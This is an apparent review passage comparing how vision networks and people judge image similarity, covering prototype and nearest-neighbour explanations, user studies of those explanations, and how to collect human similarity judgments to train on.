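Networks also use cues that people can see but give less weight, such as texture. Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on it. Shown a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, people mostly answered "cat", while the networks tended to answer "elephant". Later work reviewed by Muttenthaler and colleagues found that changing the training images or using larger datasets reduces this reliance, so texture bias comes at least partly from the training data.

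Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, compared the properties behind people's and networks' similarity judgments. Their main network was VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier. They derived its odd-one-out choices for 20 million triplets of object photographs and took the human choices from THINGS. They then fitted a small number of dimensions to predict each set of choices. This took 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from the network and which from people, looked at the images that scored highest on each dimension and judged whether they shared a meaning, such as being food, or an appearance, such as being round or green.

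Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, while VGG-16's were more often about appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks, including CLIP, showed the same pattern, although CLIP's visual bias was smaller. The overall correlation between VGG-16's similarities and people's was 0.55, but dimensions that seemed to match often differed in detail. On one that looked like "animal", the network gave very low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh, probably because cages and mesh often appear in photographs of animals and so help predict an animal label.

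The raters were members of the laboratory and had to use some judgment, but a separate check using text embeddings gave a similar result. A more important limit for example-based explanations is that THINGS questions compare different kinds of object, so meaning is an obvious basis for answering them. Someone comparing two photographs of moths has to go by appearance. The visual bias therefore better explains why a network returns a neighbour of the wrong kind than why it returns a poor match among moths.

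### Separating close alternatives without arranging distant ones

Most training objectives mainly reward telling similar things apart. A classifier's remaining errors are mostly confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. Contrastive training, which CLIP uses, pulls matching items together and pushes the others apart, so similar items are again the hardest to separate. Once a network can tell a lizard from a snake and a fern from a palm, placing the lizard closer to a dog than to the fern would barely reduce its error.

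Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found this problem in ViT-B, an image classifier that placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. To test for it more widely, they collected the Levels dataset, which contains 473 people's answers to three types of odd-one-out question. The table shows how often pretrained models matched the majority answer before any training on human judgments, and how often one person matched the majority of the others.

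| Type of question | Pretrained models | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse: images from broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 61.9% |
| Fine: images within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary: spotting where one category ends | 70.4–93.7% | 89.2% |

ViT-B scored 36.1% on the coarse questions, barely better than guessing, and 46.0% on the fine ones. The larger ViT-L classifier had the best score on category boundaries, 93.7%. Neural collapse would produce roughly this pattern of high scores at the boundaries and low scores elsewhere.

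Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues emphasise the coarse failures and describe the models as good at local similarity, such as between dog breeds. Their fine-grained scores only partly support this. DINOv1 came close to human agreement at 62.9%, but no other model scored above 58%. The fine-grained scores also matter more than the coarse ones for example-based explanations.

### Architecture, objective and data

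When Muttenthaler and colleagues compared vision models on THINGS, they also examined which features of training go with human alignment. A model's ImageNet accuracy was almost uncorrelated with its odd-one-out accuracy (the correlation was 0.099). The triplet format can't explain the weak correlation, because ImageNet accuracy was strongly correlated with performance on triplets whose answers came from category labels instead of people.

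The models were pretrained and differed in many ways at once, so comparisons between models that shared most settings are more informative. Among ResNet-50 models that differed only in training objective, odd-one-out accuracy varied substantially. Among models with the same objective but different architectures, it was similar, even though ImageNet accuracy differed a good deal. The number of parameters had no visible relationship with alignment. Among networks trained without labels, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which push different images apart, matched people better than three methods that only pull versions of the same image together, but had lower ImageNet accuracy.

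Training data also had a large effect. Models trained on captioned images or on billions of labelled ones generally did better than ImageNet models, most clearly after a linear correction fitted to human answers. But models trained on EcoSet, a dataset designed to be closer to human visual experience, did worse than ImageNet models with the same architecture.

A more recent experiment varied the labels while keeping the images and the training recipe fixed. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, made their labels in these steps:

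1. They computed the representations of about 1.26 million ImageNet images with an existing network, such as CLIP.
2. They found the directions along which those representations varied most.
3. They split the images at the median along the first direction, then along the second and the third. Each image's side of the three splits gave it one of eight labels.
4. They trained new networks from scratch to predict these labels, and others to predict the usual 1,000 classes.

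They then correlated each network's similarities between THINGS objects with similarities derived from the human choices. An AlexNet-style network trained on eight classes matched people better than its 1,000-class counterpart, with an advantage for 82% of the individual objects. It also did better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, a large recent model trained without labels.

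The new network could have acquired some of CLIP's knowledge through the labels. A label with eight possible values contains at most three bits, but CLIP determined how the images were divided. Mehta and Bonner therefore made another eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoors or outdoors. The network trained on these classes also matched human similarity judgments better than the 1,000-class network, although not as well as the one trained on CLIP's labels. CLIP's labels therefore help but aren't necessary for the improvement. Coarse classes alone aren't enough either, since classes based on raw pixels gave poor matches to brain responses.

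These results strengthen the case that the objective matters, and they fit the geometry of neural collapse. With 1,000 separate classes, placing two kinds of animal closer together than an animal and a truck does little to lower the training loss, whereas training on a few broad classes has to group many kinds of object together. But the test averaged the representations of each object's images before comparing objects, so it couldn't detect whether the network arranges images of the same object sensibly. Training on eight classes does little to reward distinguishing one moth from another. Mehta and Bonner say that fine recognition needs further learning, and they suggest training on coarse classes first and finer ones later.

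Mahner and colleagues (2026) studied which dimensions of similarity recur across 162 vision models. Raters described 80% of the most recurrent dimensions as involving meaning, either alone or together with appearance. The more recurrent half of each model's dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices more accurately than the other half (42% versus 37%).

How much a model had in common with other models was almost uncorrelated with its size (0.08) or ImageNet accuracy (−0.04), which agrees with the earlier comparison. Models trained on the larger ImageNet-21K had no more in common with other models than those trained on ordinary ImageNet. This doesn't overturn the finding that training data affects agreement with people, because the comparison had only 12 models and measured agreement between networks. The training task had a clear effect in a set of 23 ResNet-50 networks trained on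 different visual tasks, where recognising objects and scenes produced the most widely shared dimensions.

### Whether larger and more diverse training will close the gap

The best argument that scale will bring networks' sense of similarity closer to people's is that both learn about the same world. A network trained on a small dataset can succeed with shortcuts such as texture, but these fail more often as the data become more varied. Features that keep working across enough situations should be closer to the real structure of objects, which people also have to learn. Huh and colleagues' "Platonic representation hypothesis" (2024) makes a related prediction, that representations become more alike as models grow, even between text models and image models.

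Some evidence supports this view. Larger datasets reduce texture bias, and CLIP is less biased toward appearance than the ImageNet classifiers. Some of the closed chat models that Athreya and Malladi tested also beat the best plain image encoder, although a model's written answers can be a poor guide to which examples its representation would retrieve.

The evidence against relying on scale alone is stronger. The image-and-caption models that Muttenthaler and colleagues compared were trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Even after the linear correction, all of them scored between 60% and 61.5% on THINGS, where the noise ceiling is about 67%. A sixteenfold range in data made almost no difference, although these models date from 2022 or earlier. On the Levels questions, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found that two large multimodal models from 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini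 2.5 Pro, performed about as well as the better pretrained vision models, or slightly better. Both scored well below much smaller vision models trained on simulated human judgments.

In the most direct counterexample, Mehta and Bonner's networks trained on coarse labels for 10,000 images matched human similarity judgments better than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million. For broad similarity, at least, changing the labels helped more than using about a hundred times as many images.

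Convergence between models also appears to be limited. In the study of 162 models, the most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, where 1 would mean that every model had it, and Mahner and colleagues call the convergence "far from complete". They also cite a 2026 critique of the Platonic hypothesis by Gröger and colleagues, which argues that model width and depth inflate the usual measures of similarity between models. After correction for this, models still agree mainly on which items are close neighbours. Larger models may therefore come to agree on which moth is nearest while people still choose a different one.

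## What the mismatch does to explanations people see

An example that a model rates as similar to an input can mislead people in three ways. They may reject a correct prediction because the example looks nothing like the input. They may accept a wrong prediction because the example looks similar enough. Or they may get a false picture of how the model decides, even if they correctly judge which predictions to accept. Few studies measure all three problems, and some explanations reduce one while increasing another.

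### Prototypes that match the wrong part

In a ProtoPNet, the similarity scores determine the prediction, so a bad match affects the decision as well as the explanation. Each score depends only on the distance between a patch and a prototype. In Chen and colleagues' formula, a score of 4 requires a squared distance of about 0.02. The user sees each prototype next to the patch that scored highest for it, but the display doesn't show whether the two share a colour, a shape or a feature people can't see.

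Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether patches that are similar for the network also look similar to people, and the reverse. They trained three ProtoPNets on bird photographs, each with a different image network underneath. One experiment started from a correctly classified photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's head. The researchers then altered the pixels slightly to move the match to the stomach. If $S$ is the set of patches on the head, $S'$ the set on the stomach, and $s_k$ the prototype's score at patch $k$, they searched for the change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that maximises

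$$\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{k\in S'}s_k(x+\delta)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}s_k(x+\delta)$$

while no pixel moves by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. People can't see changes this small, and the networks still classified the altered photographs correctly. But the head prototype now matched the stomach, in one case with a higher score than it had on the head. Someone who monitored only the network's accuracy would have noticed nothing.

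That noise requires an attacker, but image compression is routine. In a second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of only 100 of the 200 species. They then took a compressed test photograph from one of those 100 species, found the prototype that matched it best, and replaced the photograph with its uncompressed version. The two versions look nearly identical, but the prototype's score dropped sharply. Accuracy also fell, so the network had apparently learned to treat traces of compression as a sign of the species, although the explanation still showed one part of a bird matched with another. A hospital that collects scans from two machines could have the same problem, and a bad match is harder to spot on a scan than on a bird. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and they made the networks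 more robust with extra training on altered images, though this reduced accuracy somewhat.

ProtoTree, a related design, arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each step it checks whether a prototype is present in the image and follows one of two branches. Elhadri and colleagues regard the similarity gap as unresolved. They reproduce a case in which the tree gave scores of 0.960 to 0.993 out of 1 to prototypes that look unlike the parts of the bird it matched them to.

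People's ratings suggest that this example isn't just an unlucky pick. It comes from *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which reports a series of online studies with 50 participants each. Participants' ratings of how similar the matches looked had a correlation of just 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores. The evidence of a mismatch for ProtoPNet is weaker than *HIVE* suggests. The paper reports rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52, where a negative value would mean agreement, and neither was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12). But those p-values are consistent with a sample of only ten values, which is too small to rule out a fair amount of agreement.

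Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, ran a larger test on images of birds, cars, cats and dogs. They compared six prototype networks and one method that extracts visual concepts without classifying. Crowdworkers saw two pairs side by side, each made up of a prototype and the image region it matched, and chose the pair whose two parts looked more alike. Over 1,156 comparisons, TesNet won 72% of the time, ProtoPNet 64% and ProtoTree 52%. These results rank the methods but can't show whether any of them is good, so another round of 1,984 comparisons also let people answer "both" or "none". In a separate experiment with the same format, people judged whether the prototypes themselves showed a relevant part of the object.

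| | TesNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype acceptable by itself | 95% | 66% | 90% |
| Prototype and matched region similar | 43% | 40% | 35% |

People had little trouble with the prototypes from TesNet and ProtoTree but a lot of trouble with the matches. Even for TesNet, which had the best matches of the seven methods, people found fewer than half of them similar.

Professionals can have the same doubts. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist rated ProtoPNet's explanations for breast masses and found 89% convincing when the network predicted a malignant mass, but only 50% when it predicted a benign one. One radiologist's ratings are weak evidence, but a doctor who distrusts the explanation for a correct benign result may order an unnecessary biopsy.

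### Predicting a classifier from its neighbours

Nearest neighbours can also help people anticipate what a model will do. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label photographs as being about baseball. Participants went through three blocks of 20 photographs. For each photograph, they gave their own label, guessed the classifier's, and then learned its answer. In the last two blocks, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours.

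In the final block, the people who saw neighbours predicted 14.3 of the 20 answers correctly, compared with 12.8 for the others. The difference is statistically clear, but the classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block, so a participant who always expected it to be right would have scored about 14 without looking at any neighbours.

People benefited most from seeing the neighbours when most of them belonged to the class the classifier chose, and did worse than the control group when few did. Glasgow and colleagues describe this as an effect of similarity, but they measured the neighbours' classes and didn't ask anyone how similar the photographs looked. Participants may have just guessed the most common class among the neighbours. If three of four neighbours are baseball photographs, "baseball" is a good guess whether or not any of them resembles the input.

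Seeing the neighbours also made people less accurate at labelling the photographs. Without neighbours, participants labelled about 98% of photographs correctly. With neighbours, this fell to 92% in one block and 93% in the other, and for one photograph it fell to 56%, compared with 99% in the control group. The researchers had chosen photographs whose neighbours often came from the other class, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. They also searched for neighbours on a two-dimensional map of a 4,096-number representation. Such a map can't preserve all the distances, so some of the "nearest" neighbours may not have been nearest in the full representation.

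### Neighbours compared with heatmaps

The main alternative to showing examples is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the input that most affected the prediction. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had 320 people judge whether a network's labels were correct. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. The table gives the average accuracy of their judgments.

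| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Neighbours worked best on ImageNet. A separate program produced the eye-catching-object heatmap without using the classifier, yet people did about as well with it as with GradCAM, a widely used method for explaining classifiers. GradCAM's heatmaps therefore seem to have given people little useful information about the network. In a small follow-up with machine-learning researchers, the six who saw neighbours averaged 76.7% and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%.

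On dog breeds, people were less accurate with neighbours than with no explanation. But two thirds of the images in this test had wrong labels, half of those because the researchers had altered the photographs to fool the network. When the results for unaltered dog photographs were weighted by how often easy and hard cases occur in practice, neighbours gave the best result of any method, at 82.9%.

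Examples don't always help people more than heatmaps do. Kim and colleagues hid the class names and asked people to pick the correct prediction from four, using only the explanations. On birds that the models had classified correctly, people chose the right one 71% of the time with GradCAM heatmaps, compared with 55% and 34% with the example-based methods ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Guessing would give 25%. The methods used different models and interfaces, so the gaps don't come from the type of explanation alone.

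For text, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive writing. Participants saw two nearest neighbours, a heatmap that highlighted important words, or a heatmap that highlighted words at random. All three improved their decisions, even the random heatmap, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that people learned anything about the model. Neighbours also do not always produce a gain. Liu and colleagues found that nearest neighbours chosen by a classifier trained only on labels helped people less than random examples did.

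### Accepting more, right or wrong

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) compared three groups of about 60 people each on a bird species task. The first group saw only an ordinary classifier's prediction and confidence. The second saw up to five nearest neighbours from a classifier that takes a vote among the 20 nearest training images. The third saw neighbours from a classifier that re-ranks the 50 nearest images by their five best-matching pairs of patches, with boxes marking those patches.

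Half of the predictions in the study were correct. The last row of the table recalculates the accuracy for a classifier that is right 85% of the time, which is roughly how often these classifiers are right on ordinary bird photographs. This assumes that people would behave the same way.

| | No explanation | Neighbours | Neighbours with matched patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 89.9% | 96.3% | 86.0% |
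| Wrong predictions rejected | 41.2% | 33.2% | 53.5% |
| Accuracy, half of predictions correct | 65.5% | 64.8% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy, 85% of predictions correct | 82.6% | 86.8% | 81.1% |

People who saw plain neighbours accepted about 82% of all predictions, more than either of the other groups. They rejected fewer correct predictions than the group without explanations, but they also accepted more of the wrong ones (two thirds of them). The matched patches led people to reject more correct predictions and accept fewer wrong ones. Plain neighbours therefore look worst when half the predictions are wrong and best when 85% are right, which may also be why neighbours did badly on the mostly mislabelled dog photographs and well on the natural mix. But when 85% of predictions are right, accepting all of them would already give 85% accuracy, and plain neighbours add less than two points to that.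 When missing an error is much worse than checking a correct prediction, as it might be in a hospital, the patches could still be the better choice.

These comparisons are rough because each group saw a different classifier's predictions, often on different images. On ImageNet, people with no explanation did best in this study, at 81.6% compared with 75.8% for those shown plain neighbours, which conflicts with the 2021 result.

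The bird neighbours were also faithful, because the classifier used them in its vote. They misled people partly because they looked similar. For one misclassified bird, all four people who saw the plain neighbours accepted the wrong species, while all three who saw the matched patches rejected it. So the mismatch with human similarity is only part of the problem. If training makes neighbours look more like the input, people may reject fewer correct predictions but also accept more wrong ones, unless the nearest example from the wrong class starts to look less like the input.

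Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, found a similar problem with handwritten digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. They showed 98 native English speakers a digit with three examples from the predicted class, either its nearest neighbours or examples typical of the class, and asked them to rate how correct the classification was from 1 to 5. People rated wrong classifications at 2.83 with nearest neighbours and 2.49 with typical examples. Ratings of correct classifications barely differed, at 4.35 and 4.33. An odd-looking digit has odd-looking neighbours, which make a wrong label seem plausible, while typical examples make the error easier to see.

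But typical examples reveal less about the model. Ford and Keane's formula ranks training images by how close they are to the predicted class's median image in the regions that matter to the classifier, so all inputs with the same predicted class get the same ranking. The examples show people what the class looks like, which helps them check the label, but not which cases the network treats as similar to the input.

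### A false picture of the model

Someone can judge every prediction correctly and still be wrong about how the model works. In the JPEG experiment, a user would conclude that the network recognised a part of the bird, even though compression traces also contributed to the score. More accurate judgments about birds wouldn't correct this belief.

In a deliberately extreme case, *Birds look like cars* (2025) manipulated a prototype network so that it classified bird species with 85% accuracy using prototypes of cars. A user can see that car prototypes are wrong, but the problem would be much harder to notice in another version from the paper, whose prototypes were birds from outside the training data. A network can therefore predict accurately even when its prototypes give no meaningful reasons for its predictions.

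Testing whether people can predict a model's output doesn't show whether they understand its explanations. Davoodi and colleagues showed people ProtoPNet's ten strongest prototypes for an image, each labeled with a class number, and asked which class the network had chosen. They answered correctly 96% of the time, although in the similarity test people judged only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches to be similar. Participants could succeed by picking the number that appeared most often near the top of the list, without understanding any of the matches.

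Developers seldom check for this harm. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews in detail 101 papers on prototypes in medical imaging. Of the 26 that offer explanations based on parts or cases, only four test whether the explanations are faithful.

### What a strange neighbour can reveal

A neighbour that looks wrong is sometimes the most informative part of an explanation. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen show a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, against a cloudy blue sky. The nearest-neighbour classifier labelled it a parachute, and the neighbours it retrieved were parachutes against similar skies. They are poor matches for a goat, but they show that the classifier relied on the sky. A representation that placed the photograph among other goats would presumably have avoided the error. Using a separate model to pick more natural-looking examples would have hidden the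 cause without correcting the error.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports a less visible case. For several models trained without labels, the researchers traced the similarity between pairs of images back to the pixels that produced it. In photographs of people with fish, the similarity came from the people and not the fish in every model. If such a model retrieved a photograph of a similar-looking angler holding a different species of fish, a biologist would call it a poor match, but it would also be a good reason not to use the model to identify fish.

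People can also use odd prototypes to repair a model. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) added artificial patches to bird photographs so that a ProtoPNet would learn them as a shortcut. Of the network's 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly showed a patch, and the study then asked users to find and remove those prototypes.

This is a good argument against improving the appearance of examples without changing the model, but it has limits. It applies only when users can see the cue, and they can't see compression traces or crafted noise. They also have to know enough to find the neighbour strange, and most people don't know enough about dog breeds or Kannada digits. And what makes a neighbour strange doesn't always affect the prediction, since some differences change the distance but not the label. An engineer who sees a goat among parachutes should replace the sky and check whether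 the label changes before concluding that the sky caused the prediction.

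## Collecting human similarity judgments to train on

Auditing a network's nearest neighbours takes a few hundred questions, but training a network to match people can take tens of thousands of answers. The network learns whatever patterns those answers contain, including those caused by a badly chosen question or an unrepresentative group of people. Most of these problems are easy to avoid beforehand but hard to remove afterward.

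### Question formats

In the simplest format, people choose which of two candidate images is more similar to a reference image. A nearest-neighbour search makes the same comparison, so every answer is directly useful. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), 18 people each answered 200 such questions about a set of 30 words. A three-dimensional map fitted to 90% of the answers predicted the rest with 75% accuracy, which matched how often people agreed with one another. The format's drawback is that each answer yields only one comparison.

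An odd-one-out answer yields two comparisons, because it ranks one pair as more similar than either of the others. Participants in *VICE* (2022) considered all three pairs, chose the most similar, and left out the third object. Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, collected 638,180 such answers about 4,921 photographs of faces. They argue that the third face makes the task easier by suggesting what to compare, and that nobody has to sort people into categories such as race. When they converted the answers to the two-candidate format and retrained their model, it predicted people's judgments less well. They attribute this to lost information, but they also changed the training loss. If participants pick the image to be explained as the odd one out, their answer doesn't show which of the other two is more similar to it.

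A grid yields far more comparisons. Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014), in *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, showed people a photograph of food beside $n$ others and asked them to pick the $k$ that would taste most similar. Each chosen image counts as closer than each unchosen one, which gives

$$k(n-k)$$

comparisons. Picking 4 of 16 gives 48 and took people about 10 seconds. But those 48 comparisons come from four clicks, so they overlap a good deal. And if only one of the 16 images resembles the reference, the person must still pick three more, which the dataset then records as similar.

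On a rating scale, people give each pair a number, such as 1 to 20. With 3,000 images there are about 4.5 million pairs, so they have to be rated in batches, and ratings from different batches may not be comparable. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, asked people to rate pairs of neighbouring countries. Average ratings were higher when a list mixed European and American pairs than when it covered one continent, although the same pairs were rated in both cases. A network trained on merged batches could learn which batch a pair came from.

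Arranging items on a screen is efficient for small sets. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) had experts arrange 20 written statements on a canvas, placing similar ones close together. One arrangement contains 3,420 comparisons of two statements with a third and took roughly 10 minutes in the online version. Some participants found it hard to fit all the relationships into two dimensions, so small differences in distance may mean nothing. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore also checked agreement after dropping near-ties. Pairs of experts agreed on about 90% of comparisons in which each expert had placed one statement at least 3.1 times as far from the third as the other.

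Comparing two separate pairs, as Li and colleagues did, suits this purpose least. The pairs share no reference image, so the answer doesn't rank candidates for any given image. The format can also favour familiar items. In one of Tversky's experiments, 67% of one group chose East and West Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, and 70% of another group chose them as the more different pair. People knew more about the Germanies, so they could think of more shared features and more differences between them.

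### Looks alike or means the same

A caterpillar and the moth it turns into belong to the same species but look nothing alike. If a question asks only which images are "similar", some people will match them and others won't, and a network trained on the answers will learn a mixture of shared species and visual resemblance. For explanations of image classifiers, it is usually better to ask "Which of these looks more like the first picture?", because users will compare what they see. For written reports, the question might be which one describes the same problem as the first report.

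Telling people to ignore a feature doesn't always work. Andrews and colleagues told people to ignore facial expression, lighting and accessories, but two of the 22 dimensions their model learned were smiling and neutral expressions. A program that used this model to retrieve similar faces would match them partly by whether they were smiling. It's safer to control such features in the images, for example by cropping out backgrounds, than to rely on people to ignore them.

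Asking people what is "similar" rather than what is "different" can change their answers. Tversky's results suggest that people give shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference. Participants in *VICE* looked for the most similar pair, while those in the face study looked for the person least similar to the other two. A small pilot should test whether these tasks give the same answers, even though they sound equivalent.

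### Choosing which images to compare

Random triplets are as poor for training a model to make fine distinctions as they are for testing whether it can. With 200 equally common bird species, 180,000 random triplets would include only four or five that show three birds of the same species.

Comparisons within a class address this directly, and the most relevant ones compare neighbours the program already retrieves. As in an audit, some candidates should come from another model's list and some should be drawn at random from the class, so that the data also include good matches that the program ranks low. A few comparisons across classes are also worth including, as in the Levels data, which mix coarse and fine questions.

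Software can also choose the questions whose answers are likely to be most informative. Wilber and colleagues tested one such method, which picks single comparisons. They report that it did not outperform random selection, although after the first dollar of spending, a map built from its questions got 40% of comparisons wrong, against 48% for random questions. Having people pick 4 of 16 images from a grid reduced the error to 23% for the same money, so the format mattered much more than how the questions were chosen. However, grids cover the images unevenly, because images that resemble many others get picked more often.

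### Repeated answers, attention checks and cost

For training, one answer per question is usually enough. If 75% of people would choose a particular candidate, a single answer matches that choice 75% of the time, and the majority of three answers matches it 84% of the time. For the same money, researchers could instead collect single answers to three different questions, which cover more images, and training averages out much of the noise. Andrews and colleagues collected one answer per triplet, as the THINGS researchers mostly did.

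A test set needs repeated answers to each trial so that researchers can estimate the noise ceiling directly. Born and colleagues had only one answer per trial, so they had to pool trials whose images came from the same classes. Andrews and colleagues collected 22 to 25 answers on each of 1,000 new triplets and estimated a ceiling of 65.5%.

To remove careless answers, Andrews and colleagues excluded people who responded too fast, followed a fixed pattern or left questions unfinished. Wilber and colleagues made 20% of their screens attention checks and found the answers good enough not to need filtering. A fair check might include a slightly cropped copy of the reference among the candidates. If a check required people to match a moth with another moth even when a butterfly looked more similar, it would remove people for following the instructions. The remaining answers would then match the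 class labels more often than people's actual judgments do.

The table estimates the cost of 180,000 comparisons for a dataset of 3,000 images. It uses the median times that Wilber and colleagues measured for grids, and assumes 3.5 seconds for a single comparison and pay of $15 an hour, the rate Andrews and colleagues paid.

| Format | Comparisons per screen | Seconds per screen | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
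| Two candidates | 1 | 3.5 | 175 | $2,625 |
| Pick 2 of 8 | 12 | 5.8 | 24 | $362 |
| Pick 4 of 16 | 48 | 9.6 | 10 | $150 |

With the middle option, each image is the reference on five screens. A test set of 1,000 two-candidate questions with 20 answers each adds 19 hours, or $292. If 20% of all screens are attention checks and the crowdworking platform charges a 20% fee, the total is about $980. Moths may take longer to compare than plates of food. Hiring specialists at $150 an hour would raise the total to almost $10,000.

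That amount of data is probably enough to be useful. Andrews and colleagues trained one version of their model on about 72,000 answers, and it predicted new judgments of the same faces better than networks trained to recognise people or label facial attributes.

### Why similarity isn't one fixed quantity

All of this assumes that people have a stable sense of similarity that a distance can represent, but Tversky argued that they often don't. A distance must be the same in both directions, yet 66 of 69 students preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. He then asked two groups of 77 people to rate how similar the countries in 21 pairs were, reversing the order of each pair for the second group. Average ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first.

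Distances must also obey the triangle inequality, which means two things close to a third can't be very far from each other. In a counterexample Tversky adapted from William James, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

His alternative treats each object as a set of features. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of $a$ and $b$, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

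$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A\setminus B)-\beta f(B\setminus A)$$

where $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. Shared features raise similarity, and features that belong to only one of the objects lower it. Tversky proposed that people focus on the first object in the comparison, so $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. If the prominence of separate features adds up, then

$$S(a,b)-S(b,a)=(\alpha-\beta)\,\big(f(B)-f(A)\big)$$

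so the similarity is greater when the second object is the more prominent one.

This asymmetry harms nearest-neighbour search less than it seems to. For a fixed input, the formula equals a symmetric similarity plus a bonus of $\tfrac12(\alpha-\beta)f(C)$ for each candidate $c$, apart from a constant. A striking, well-known moth would therefore be chosen more often than a symmetric measure predicts. A network trained on such answers may retrieve the same few striking examples for many inputs, which a developer can detect by counting how often each example appears. Asking "Which two are similar to each other?" should weaken the effect, since it doesn't put either object first.

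Tversky also reported that people's choices depend on the other options shown. He asked which of three countries was most similar to Austria and changed only one of the three.

| Third option | Sweden | Hungary | Third option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky concluded that adding Norway makes people group the Nordic countries together, which leaves Austria with Hungary. A simpler explanation is that Norway takes votes from Sweden, since the two together got 40%, not far below Sweden's 49% in the other group. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the experiments and had people rank the options as well as choose one, because vote splitting can't affect whether Sweden ranks above Hungary. The shift in choices appeared again but was smaller (a standardised effect of 0.23), while the shift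 in rankings was 0.09 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. One of the two studies that used drawn faces still found a clear shift in rankings, so context may matter more for visible features.

Near-duplicate images in a grid can split the vote. If people may pick only two images and the grid contains three nearly identical ones, the dataset will record one of them as less similar than the other two. Removing near-duplicates from each grid avoids this.

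Nosofsky's reply to Tversky keeps the geometric space but lets attention change the weight of each dimension. In context $c$, the distance becomes

$$d_c(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i(c)\,(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

If people give geography the most weight when they compare Jamaica with Cuba, and politics the most when they compare Cuba with Russia, the three judgments no longer conflict, because each uses a different distance. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky mapped 16 simple stimuli based on how often people confused them. With different weights for each task, the same map accurately predicted how people sorted the stimuli in four categorisation tasks. Reweighting alone doesn't make similarity asymmetric, because the distance is still the same in both directions, but adding a prominence bonus for each item would.

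### Adding context to a model's similarities

Born and colleagues applied this idea to the vision models that had to pick the odd one out of three images in the context of a fourth. The similarity between images $i$ and $j$ in context $c$ is

$$s_{ij|c}=\tilde x_i^{\top}A_c\,\tilde x_j$$

where $\tilde x_i$ is the image's representation after a fixed correction and rescaling to length 1. A small trained layer computes the matrix $A_c$ from the context image. Unlike Nosofsky's weights, $A_c$ can stretch the space in any direction and not just along set dimensions. Training penalises large departures from the original similarities.

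They trained on about a million trials and tested on 125,710 others. The table compares each unmodified model with a version that uses only the fixed correction and a version that also uses context. SigLIP is a model trained on images and captions, and ViT is an image classifier. The "aligned" models had already been fine-tuned on simulated human judgments.

| | Unmodified | Fixed correction | With context |
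|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, aligned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, aligned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

For the aligned models, another fixed correction added at most about two points, while taking context into account added about nine. So much of their remaining disagreement with people came from using the same similarities in every context. More training on human judgments without context would probably not have fixed this.

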